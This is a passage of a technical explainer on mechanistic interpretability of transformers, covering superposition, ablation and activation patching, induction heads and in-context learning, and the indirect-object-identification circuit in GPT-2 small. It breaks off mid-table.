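# Abstractions for mechanistic interpretability of transformers: circuits, polytopes, clusters, quotients and other descriptions

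## What a simplified description of a transformer must preserve

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs, by examining the numbers inside it. Most of the work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone with a copy of a transformer can inspect all of its weights, which are fixed after training, and all of its activations, which the network computes for each input. But even very small models have millions of these numbers, too many for a person to follow. Researchers therefore describe the network with something simpler, such as a diagram of the few parts that matter for one task, or a machine with a handful of states. This description leaves out most of the network, and whether it explains anything depends on what it preserves.

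*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another goal such as controlling it. Researchers work towards this by dividing the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. A transformer's architecture already divides it into layers, attention heads and neurons, but the paper argues that these are poor units for explanation.

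### What a transformer computes

A transformer language model predicts what comes next in a piece of text. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and the model adds information about the token's position to it. The model then keeps one vector per position, called the residual stream, which each layer updates in turn.

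Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million weights. It has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream 256 numbers wide, four attention heads and 1,024 neurons. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has much the same architecture, but with 96 layers and 175 billion weights.

Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both add their output to the stream. If hᵢ₋₁ is the residual stream entering layer i, the update is

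h′ᵢ = hᵢ₋₁ + Attnᵢ(hᵢ₋₁)

hᵢ = h′ᵢ + MLPᵢ(h′ᵢ)

so that after n layers

hₙ = h₀ + the sum, over layers i = 1 to n, of [Attnᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + MLPᵢ(h′ᵢ)],

where h₀ is the embedding. Most models also normalise the vector before each part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, leave this step out of their formulas, because for a fixed input it comes close to a rescaling plus changes that neighbouring weights can absorb. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew attention to what the additive form makes possible. The final vector is a sum with one term per component, so a researcher can ask what each term contributed to the prediction. The terms do depend on one another, since a late layer computes its own term from everything that earlier layers added.

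Attention moves information between positions. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of the word "plays", whose vector needs some trace of the fact that the player is Jordan. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three weight matrices, which yields a query q, a key k and a value v for each position. To update position t, the head compares the query there with the key at every position s up to and including t:

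Aₜₛ = softmax over s of (qₜ · kₛ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream at t. All the heads in a layer do this in parallel, and their outputs are summed.

The MLP works on each position separately and computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ produces a longer list of numbers, typically four times the width of the residual stream. The function σ then acts on each number by itself. In the original design σ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the resulting list is the activation of one neuron, and W₂ converts the list back to the width of the stream. After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream into logits, one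 score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Why the raw numbers explain so little

Even a reader with unlimited time could not count on understanding the residual stream one coordinate at a time, because the architecture gives no reason for a single coordinate to represent something like the past tense. If we apply a rotation to every matrix that adds to the stream and undo it in every matrix that takes input from the stream, the coordinates change but the model's outputs stay exactly the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning a set of axes that the computation singles out. In trained models, however, individual coordinates do have some special significance. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes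 this to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalises each coordinate separately.

MLP neurons look more promising, because σ acts on each of them separately, so a rotation would change the result. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. A label such as "the neuron for legal language" may then fit the examples someone looked at but miss the rest of what the neuron does. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem.

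The best-known explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a network represents a feature (a property of the input, such as "this text is in French") as a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed combination of coordinates, and the further the activation vector extends along it, the more strongly the feature is present. A 256-dimensional space has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for many more that are almost at right angles. According to the hypothesis, networks use these overlapping directions to store more features than they have dimensions.

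*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrates superposition in a tiny network trained to compress five features x into two dimensions with a matrix W and then recover them as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). When the features were active on every input, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. It kept all five when each was rarely active, with their directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative bias b followed by the ReLU can remove this interference if few features are active at once. With more feature directions than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several features. This would account for polysemantic neurons, though they can also arise without superposition.

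Overlap makes the weights misleading too. Turner, Wu and Batson replaced the MLP neurons of their small model with 4,096 learned features, then multiplied out the matrices so that every pair of endpoints, such as an input token and an output token, had a direct connection. This turned 2.9 million weights into about 331 million connections. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which requires predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection is a by-product of representing thousands of tokens in 256 dimensions, and other paths through the model normally outweigh it. Someone who listed the largest connections would therefore have reported a rule that only makes the model's predictions worse. Deleting the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output raised the model's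 loss, its average prediction error, by only 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of roughly 3.3 at the end of training, but this still left about 100 million connections for a one-layer model.

### Ablation and activation patching

Since size is a poor guide to function, researchers change something inside the network and observe the effect on the output. In an ablation, they remove a component by overwriting its activation. The simplest replacement is zero, but *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a head's output is always near some large value, setting it to zero gives the later layers inputs unlike those they received in training, and the drop in performance may reflect that mismatch more than the loss of the head's information. Mean ablation disrupts the later layers less because it replaces the component's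 activation with its average over many inputs.

Activation patching takes the replacement from another input. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher records a head's activation on the Italian prompt, runs the model on the French one, and swaps in the recorded value at the right moment, leaving the rest of the computation to proceed as usual. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a set of components S on input x is

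s(x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced)),

where f is the model and M is some measure of its output, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If M is 4 on the French prompt and −4 on the Italian one, and the patch lowers it from 4 to 1, the head accounts for 3 of the 8 points between them, at least when nothing else changes.

The choice of replacement determines what the experiment can detect. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation and patching from another input delete only the information that varies across the inputs and preserve what the inputs share. Researchers often want this, for example to separate how a model handles countries from how it handles English grammar. But it also means that a head doing the same indispensable job on both prompts will show no effect.

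### Four ways to simplify

The most direct simplification is to keep part of the network and drop the rest. A transformer's computation forms a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph proposed to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers test it by ablating the circuit, which should destroy the behaviour, and by ablating everything outside it, which should leave the behaviour intact. Small circuits seldom pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

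Another approach keeps all the neurons and divides up the inputs. A ReLU neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its input. Inputs that turn on the same neurons form a region, and within each region a network of ReLU layers computes one affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift. The function max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1), for instance, has three regions, with slope 0 below x = 0, slope 1 between 0 and 1, and slope 2 above 1. In a transformer, this applies only to MLPs that use ReLU or a similar activation function. It does not apply to attention, which uses a softmax. Regions can also be defined from data by grouping nearby activations.

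A third simplification merges internal states when the differences between them affect nothing later. It sorts the states into classes and treats each class as a single state. Mathematicians call the result a quotient. All states in a class must produce the same output, and any further input must send them all to the same next class. The merged system can then run without the discarded details. The idea is older than transformers. Barez and colleagues point to work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read a text one item at a time. Researchers sorted the networks' hidden states into a few classes and wrote down the finite-state machine that connected them.

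Finally, one can try to keep the whole computation and rewrite it in units that are easier to understand. If features are directions, then an activation vector h is approximately a sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where the φs are feature directions and only a few of the αs are nonzero on any given input. There may be far more features than the network has dimensions, but a person has to look at only the active ones. One can also try to split the weights into components that add up to the original weights. Such rewriting can make each piece clearer but greatly increase the number of pieces, as the 331 million connections above illustrate. In practice, researchers mix the approaches, for instance by drawing circuits whose nodes are learned features.

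### Fidelity, scope and tractability

Descriptions this different need to be compared by common standards, such as fidelity, scope and tractability. Fidelity is how closely a description predicts what the network does, including when someone intervenes on it. Many papers call this faithfulness. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where they also go through the same steps. The theory of causal abstraction formally defines what it means for the steps to match. Scope is the range of inputs, and the share of the network, that a description covers. Tractability is how easily people can find, check and understand the description.

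If a description did not have to be tractable, the best description of a network would be the network itself. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accepts this "straightforward explanation" as valid because the full computational graph is causal, falsifiable and about the right object. But the graph is too complex to be useful.

The parity of a ten-bit string shows how the three criteria can conflict. The task is to output 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A table with a row for every string is exact and covers everything, but it has 1,024 rows. A machine with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", is just as exact and much shorter. It starts in "even so far", changes state when it reads a 1 and stays in the same state when it reads a 0. The machine is this short because it is a quotient that merges the 2,047 possible prefixes, including the empty one and the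 complete strings, into two classes by parity. This merging preserves the answer because two prefixes of the same length and parity give the same output when the same bits follow.

The rule "output 1 if any bit is 1" is correct on all 11 strings with at most one 1, so an experimenter who tested only those strings would find no difference between the rule and the machine. Over all 1,024 strings, it is correct on 513: the 512 odd ones and the string of all zeros. On the 1,013 strings with two or more 1s, it is correct on 502, slightly worse than chance. This rule also merges prefixes into two classes ("no 1 yet" and "some 1 already"), and the current class and the next bit determine the next class. It fails because it puts strings with one 1 and strings with two 1s in the same class, though they need different answers.

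The two-state machine is exact on every string, but it may still misdescribe a particular network. Suppose a one-layer transformer's last position attends equally to all ten bits, and its MLP uses the average to work out whether the number of 1s is odd. The machine predicts all the transformer's outputs, but it also implies that something at the fifth position records the parity of the first five bits, and that changing this record would flip the answer. However, the vector entering the layer at the fifth position contains only the fifth bit. Replacing it with the vector from a string that has the same fifth bit but opposite parity over the first five bits leaves the output unchanged.

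In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers to read a sequence of rearrangements of four objects and name the combined rearrangement after each step. Of the 24 possible rearrangements, 12 take an even number of swaps to produce and 12 take an odd number. After five million training updates, one model named the exact rearrangement at least 75% of the time for sequences of up to nine steps. Between steps 17 and 100, it still got the even-or-odd class right 99.67% of the time, but in those cases it picked the right rearrangement only 8.28% of the time, close to the 8.33% expected from guessing among 12. A two-state description that tracks only the class therefore predicts the model's accuracy on long sequences without fitted parameters, but it misses most of what the model can do on short ones. It is less clear whether the model actually steps between two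 states. In 28 runs on seven tasks of this type, shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the predictions beyond the range where the models were exact. A two-state machine would produce this result, but so would an attention head that tallies all the odd rearrangements at once.

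## The induction circuit in small attention-only transformers

Predictions alone did not show whether Zhang and Li's transformers really step between two states. In a small enough transformer, one can answer this kind of question by working out the mechanism from the weights, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021 for transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. A typical one had 12 attention heads per layer, a residual stream 768 numbers wide, and queries, keys and values 64 numbers long. Their best-known finding is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B.

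### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let xₜ be the residual stream at position t. A head's query there is W_Q xₜ, and its key at position s is W_K xₛ. Leaving out the fixed division by √d, the score that enters the softmax is

qₜ · kₛ = (W_Q xₜ)ᵀ(W_K xₛ) = xₜᵀ W_QK xₛ, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K.

The head then averages the values W_V xₛ and multiplies the result by W_O, so it adds to the stream at t

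the sum over s of Aₜₛ W_OV xₛ, with W_OV = W_O W_V.

The four matrices therefore affect the model only through two products. For instance, doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes every query and key but none of the scores. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head attends, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what it copies from there. Each matrix is 768 by 768 but has rank at most 64, because the information passes through only 64 numbers. A head can therefore read from and write to only a small part of the stream, and two heads that use different parts need not affect each other.

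### One layer as a sum of paths

In a one-layer model, every head works directly on the token embeddings. The models of Elhage and colleagues add position information only when they compute queries and keys, so it never enters the stream. Let eₛ be the vector that identifies the token at position s, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the matrix that turns the final stream into logits, the logits at position t are

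W_U W_E eₜ + the sum, over heads h and positions s, of Aʰₜₛ W_U W_OVʰ W_E eₛ.

This rewriting is called path expansion because each term follows one route from the input tokens to the logits. A model with 12 heads has 13 routes. The direct route skips the heads and depends only on the current token, so it can represent only bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". Each other route passes through one head. If we hold the attention weights Aʰₜₛ fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

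Two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, describe a head almost completely. W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the attention score between any current token and any earlier one, ignoring position. W_U W_OV W_E gives the change in every logit when the head attends to a given token. Together they encode skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token jointly make a certain next token more likely. For example, "keep … in" makes "mind" more likely.

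The tables also show why a head can promote wrong phrases. One table links "keep" to the current token and the other links it to the next token, but neither table links all three tokens. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models.

By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly did copying, raising the probability of the tokens they attended to. Some also copied words that the tokenizer splits differently depending on where they appear. For example, when " Ralph" with a leading space, which is one token, had appeared earlier, the model predicted "alph" after an "R" at the start of a paragraph.

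The path expansion is faithful and covers the whole model, but it is hardly tractable. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a model this way to knowing how a giant linear regression works without being able to keep all of it in mind.

### How heads in two layers combine

In a two-layer model, the input to a second-layer head includes what the first-layer heads have added to the residual stream. These additions can affect the head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call the three cases Q-, K- and V-composition.

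V-composition is the easiest to analyse. If head 1 moves information from position r to s and head 2 then moves it from s to t, the pair behaves like one extra head with attention pattern A²A¹ and output-value matrix W_OV² W_OV¹, where the superscripts label the heads. For example, two heads that each attend one token back together carry information two tokens forward. A model with two layers of 12 heads has 144 such "virtual attention heads", so its path expansion has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. To test whether the virtual heads mattered, the researchers fixed all the attention patterns and reran the model without the paths that pass through two heads. The loss changed little, so they set these paths aside.

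Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, which no single extra head can reproduce. The score xₜᵀ W_QK xₛ can still be expanded in the same way. The query and the key can each draw on the token itself or on any of the 12 first-layer heads, so each second-layer head has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. To find the large ones, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the relevant matrices and compared the size of each product with the size expected from random matrices. In the model they examined, only K-composition stood out, and it connected a single first-layer head to several second-layer heads.

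They later found a bug in the code behind this comparison. The corrected figure still shows the main connection. But the first circuit diagram was too simple, even for a model this small, because two of the second-layer heads also depend on another first-layer head, one that attends to the last several tokens.

### An induction head at work

Suppose the text so far is A B C D A. The first-layer head, called the previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the residual stream. After the first layer, each position holds both its own token and the token before it.

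| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match with the last token, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | B | "previous token was A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "previous token was B" | no |
| 4 | D | "previous token was C" | no |
| 5 | A | "previous token was D" | no |

The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 5, it computes its query from the current token, A, but its keys come from the information that the previous-token head added. The query therefore matches the key at position 2, where B follows A. Position 1 also contains A, but it scores low because A did not come before it. The head then copies B from position 2 to position 5 in a form that W_U turns into a higher logit for B. If nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has little effect.

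In the expanded score, the term responsible is

eₜᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E) eₛ₋₁,

which compares the current token with the token before position s. A one-layer model of this kind has no such term. Its key at position 2 depends on B and the position alone, so the head cannot tell what came before B.

The two-layer rule works for any A and B, so it is easy to test. Elhage and colleagues gave the model sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right tokens.

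A second test used only the weights. If the explanation is right, the matrix in brackets above should match each token with itself, and W_U W_OV² W_E should make each token raise its own logit. The researchers checked this using the matrices' eigenvalues. A matrix M has eigenvalue λ if Mv = λv for some nonzero vector v. A positive λ means, roughly, that a group of tokens raises its own scores. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but for the induction heads, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive. The researchers had picked these heads for the size of their K-composition, which doesn't determine the eigenvalues' signs, so the selection didn't guarantee this result. The result doesn't prove the explanation, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

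### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts, which is called in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are responsible for most of this improvement. They measured in-context learning as the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th. Their 34 models included small models with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six larger models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. They could not reliably identify induction heads from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined them by behaviour. Given a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's logit.

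The first evidence was the timing. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. In the same window, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a visible bump. The one-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

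The changes in individual predictions also fit. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at finishing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", since "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

But the two could appear together because they share a cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may at this point learn a general ability to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads along with other useful circuits. The timing is also less precise for the larger models, for which they had only about 15 training snapshots, compared with 200 for the small ones.

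They therefore changed the architecture. In the "smeared key" version, each head mixes a position's key with the key before it:

kₛ ← σ(α)kₛ + (1 − σ(α))kₛ₋₁.

Here α is a learned number and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. A key can now contain the previous token without help from another head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, the one-layer model showed the sudden improvement, and the two-layer model showed it earlier than before. A one-layer model cannot combine heads across layers, so the improvement does not require that more general ability. The ability could still contribute to the improvement in large models, where the new architecture was not tried.

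The strongest evidence came from ablation. When the researchers removed heads one at a time from the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning depended on induction heads, which gave them strong causal evidence that these heads provide most of it. For small models with MLPs, the evidence for the same claim was also causal, but they rated it only medium. Some in-context learning there may come from heads and MLPs acting together, and removing a head does not show how much it contributes to that joint effect. They had no ablations for the larger models, so the evidence there was correlational.

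The larger models contained heads that met the definition and also did more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another handled lists such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type, although only about a quarter of the lines would be of that type by chance. These few chosen examples make the proposal more plausible but don't show how much of in-context learning such heads explain.

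The measure also limits the claim. After the sudden rise, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model scored about the same. Large models do predict better, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and comparing tokens 50 and 500 misses this.

### What breaks with MLPs and many layers

Path expansion multiplies the matrices along each path through the model. An MLP applies a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so they can't be multiplied together, and the logits are no longer linear in the tokens even when the attention patterns are fixed. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues point out that attention-only analysis covers less than the remaining third, because many attention heads interact with MLPs.

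Even without MLPs, the number of paths through a transformer grows exponentially with depth. With the attention patterns fixed, a path passes through one head or none at each layer, so a model with L layers of H heads has (1 + H)ᴸ paths. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 paths for one layer, 169 for two and about 23 trillion for twelve. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues studied has 40 layers of 40 heads, giving about 3 × 10⁶⁴ paths, not counting those through MLPs. Researchers can remove all paths of a given length at once and measure their combined effect, but this does not identify the few that matter. Work on larger models has therefore often used ablation and patching to look for circuits instead.

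A definition based on behaviour avoids these problems, but it can group different mechanisms under one name. Olsson and colleagues found signs of a second way to build an induction head in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which adds position information to the stream. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one in its query and attends to the token there. The earlier head's information enters the query instead of the key, but both versions predict B after A B … A, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model.

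### From tokens to features

Elhage and colleagues wrote their tables in terms of tokens because they had no way to extract learned features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a short note by Chris Olah, one of the framework's original authors, restates it in terms of features. A previous-token head turns a feature X into prev(X), meaning "the previous token had X". An induction head matches X in its query with prev(X) in its keys, so it attends to a position just after an earlier X. It then turns the feature Y at that position into say(Y), a feature that makes the model produce Y. X and Y can be tokens or something broader, such as a word's meaning. Olah explains that the eigenvalue test worked in small models because the embeddings roughly stand for "the token is X" and the unembeddings for "say X". The note offers no new measurements, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like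 remarks at a lab meeting.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied the idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained a second network to write each residual stream vector as a sum of a few feature directions. If xₜ ≈ Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ and xₛ ≈ Σⱼ bⱼfⱼ, then the attention score is approximately

Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼ (fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ),

with one term for each pair of features. Bias and error terms make up the difference.

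The researchers gave the model the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". The simple circuit would match the second "Aunt" with a record at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". The heads in this model matched less exactly, with attention scores that came partly from features for names in general and partly from features for the names of aunts and uncles. The earlier heads that carried "Aunt" to "Sally" were also less exact. They attended from "Sally" to "Aunt" largely because "Sally" is a first name and "Aunt" is a title, though the researchers did not examine the role of position.

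To test this account, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature for aunts' and uncles' names in the keys of about 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and named generic aunts instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suggest that some heads normally make up for others that stop attending. If so, ablating one head at a time would also understate that head's importance. The attention score of a single head can also have several sources. With "Aunt Mary Sue", one match involved "Mary" and the token after it, and a separate match involved the names of aunts and uncles.

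The matching can involve sound as well as meaning. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in the same model that attends from "gleam" at the end of a line of verse to the line break after "dream". Its query and key match on the vowel sound, but it then copies the line break as a simple induction head would, so all the fuzziness in this example is in the query-key matrix. Attention scores in other models also have interpretable parts. For example, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) locates small subspaces for semantic categories in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B.

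K-composition also occurs in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". The tokens alone do not explain this connection. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity onto "a", and the later head used them in its keys. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as expected of a head that mostly links places that do not belong together.

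The same study shows that a narrow test can mislead. Earlier work had identified a head that helps the model keep track of line width. On a broad sample of text, the head also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The features suggested that it did so for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

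## The circuit for choosing a name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 117 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and an MLP. That is too large for path expansion, so in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to trace a single behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI), through the model. In IOI, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

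The prompts came from 15 sentence templates, filled in with random names, places and objects, with the two names in both orders. Across 100,000 prompts, the correct name had a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. This comparison leaves out every other word the model might produce. The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on the task. The circuit therefore describes how the model chooses between two names.

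### The algorithm and the heads

A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure. In the table, S1 and S2 are the first and second "John", IO is "Mary", and END is the final word "to". Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

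| Group | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after S1 | S1 | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | signals that "John" is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | the token after S1 | gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
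| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | mostly copies names when the name movers are missing |

The negative name movers are not part of the procedure. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit its loss when it is wrong.

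### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so it mixes the head's direct effect with effects that pass through other heads. Path patching separates them. To measure how much a head h affects a receiver r, such as a later head's query or the final logits, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations.
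2. Run it again on the original prompt, but give h its output from the altered prompt and freeze all other heads at their original outputs. Save the value that arrives at r.
3. Run the original prompt once more, insert the saved value at r, and let everything after r respond.

The fall in the logit difference measures how important the path from h to r is. The MLPs are not frozen in step 2, so this measurement includes effects that go through them.

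Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Only a few late heads, including the three name movers, had large direct effects on the logits. To check that the name movers copy names, they took the residual stream at a name, after the first MLP, and multiplied it by each head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The name's logit was among the five highest more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

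Next, the researchers looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and found the four S-inhibition heads. These heads could be passing on the repeated name, its first position, or both. To find out which, they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when only the name was wrong, to −0.99 when only the position was wrong, and to −3.16 when both were. The model therefore uses both signals, but position matters more.

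Earlier in the circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. In repeated text, an induction head copies the token it attends to, but here its output serves as a pointer to S1. Wang and colleagues did not explain how the heads compute this pointer or what the MLPs do. The model could still do the task when they removed any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of these later MLPs together.

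### Three tests of a circuit

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when every head outside C is ablated. Wang and colleagues ablated a head by replacing its output with its average over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but preserves the grammar. They did not ablate the MLPs.

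**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)|, the gap between the model's logit difference and the circuit's, to be small. The gap was 0.46 and the model's logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

**Completeness** requires the circuit C and the model M to score similarly when we remove the same heads from both. For every set of heads K in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can produce a logit difference of 4 alone. A circuit that includes only the first is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that sub-circuit from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 4.

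**Minimality** requires that, for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large. In the example, a circuit with both sub-circuits passes, because each part of one sub-circuit becomes essential once the other is removed.

The IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all. It did well on random sets and on whole groups of heads, but a greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. Every head passed the minimality test, though some had an effect of only about 1% of the original logit difference.

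A simpler 13-head circuit, which leaves out the negative and backup name movers and some of the less clear-cut heads, was about as faithful as the full one. But tests that removed random sets or whole groups of heads showed much more easily that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone would have given Wang and colleagues no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers at once. Path patching had shown that the name movers had the largest positive direct effects on the answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads changed their behaviour. Some contributed more to the correct name, while the negative name movers opposed it less, and one of them began to support it.

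The researchers chose the eight backup heads by an arbitrary cut-off, a direct effect of more than 2% after the ablation. Before the ablation, four of the heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two attended mainly to the subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, may have taught the model to compensate in this way, but they did not test this.

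This makes ablation hard to interpret. A small effect may only mean that other heads have taken over, as Kamath and colleagues suspected in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that a component's importance then depends on which others are present. Path patching partly avoids the problem because it freezes the other heads while it measures the direct effect. But finding out what the model would do without its name movers requires ablation, because the result includes the other heads' compensation.

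### Prompts that break the algorithm

All the prompts used to find the circuit repeat the subject and mention the indirect object once. If the model removes repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated, for example when a sentence about Mary's good day is added just before John hands over the milk. Wang and colleagues found that the model rated the wrong name as more likely on 23% of such prompts. The rate was 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John instead, so the extra length was not the cause. The circuit helped them predict this weakness, though they concede that someone could have found these prompts without it.

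The procedure doesn't explain why the model still usually gets the answer right. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the original circuit on 200 prompts of each kind:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
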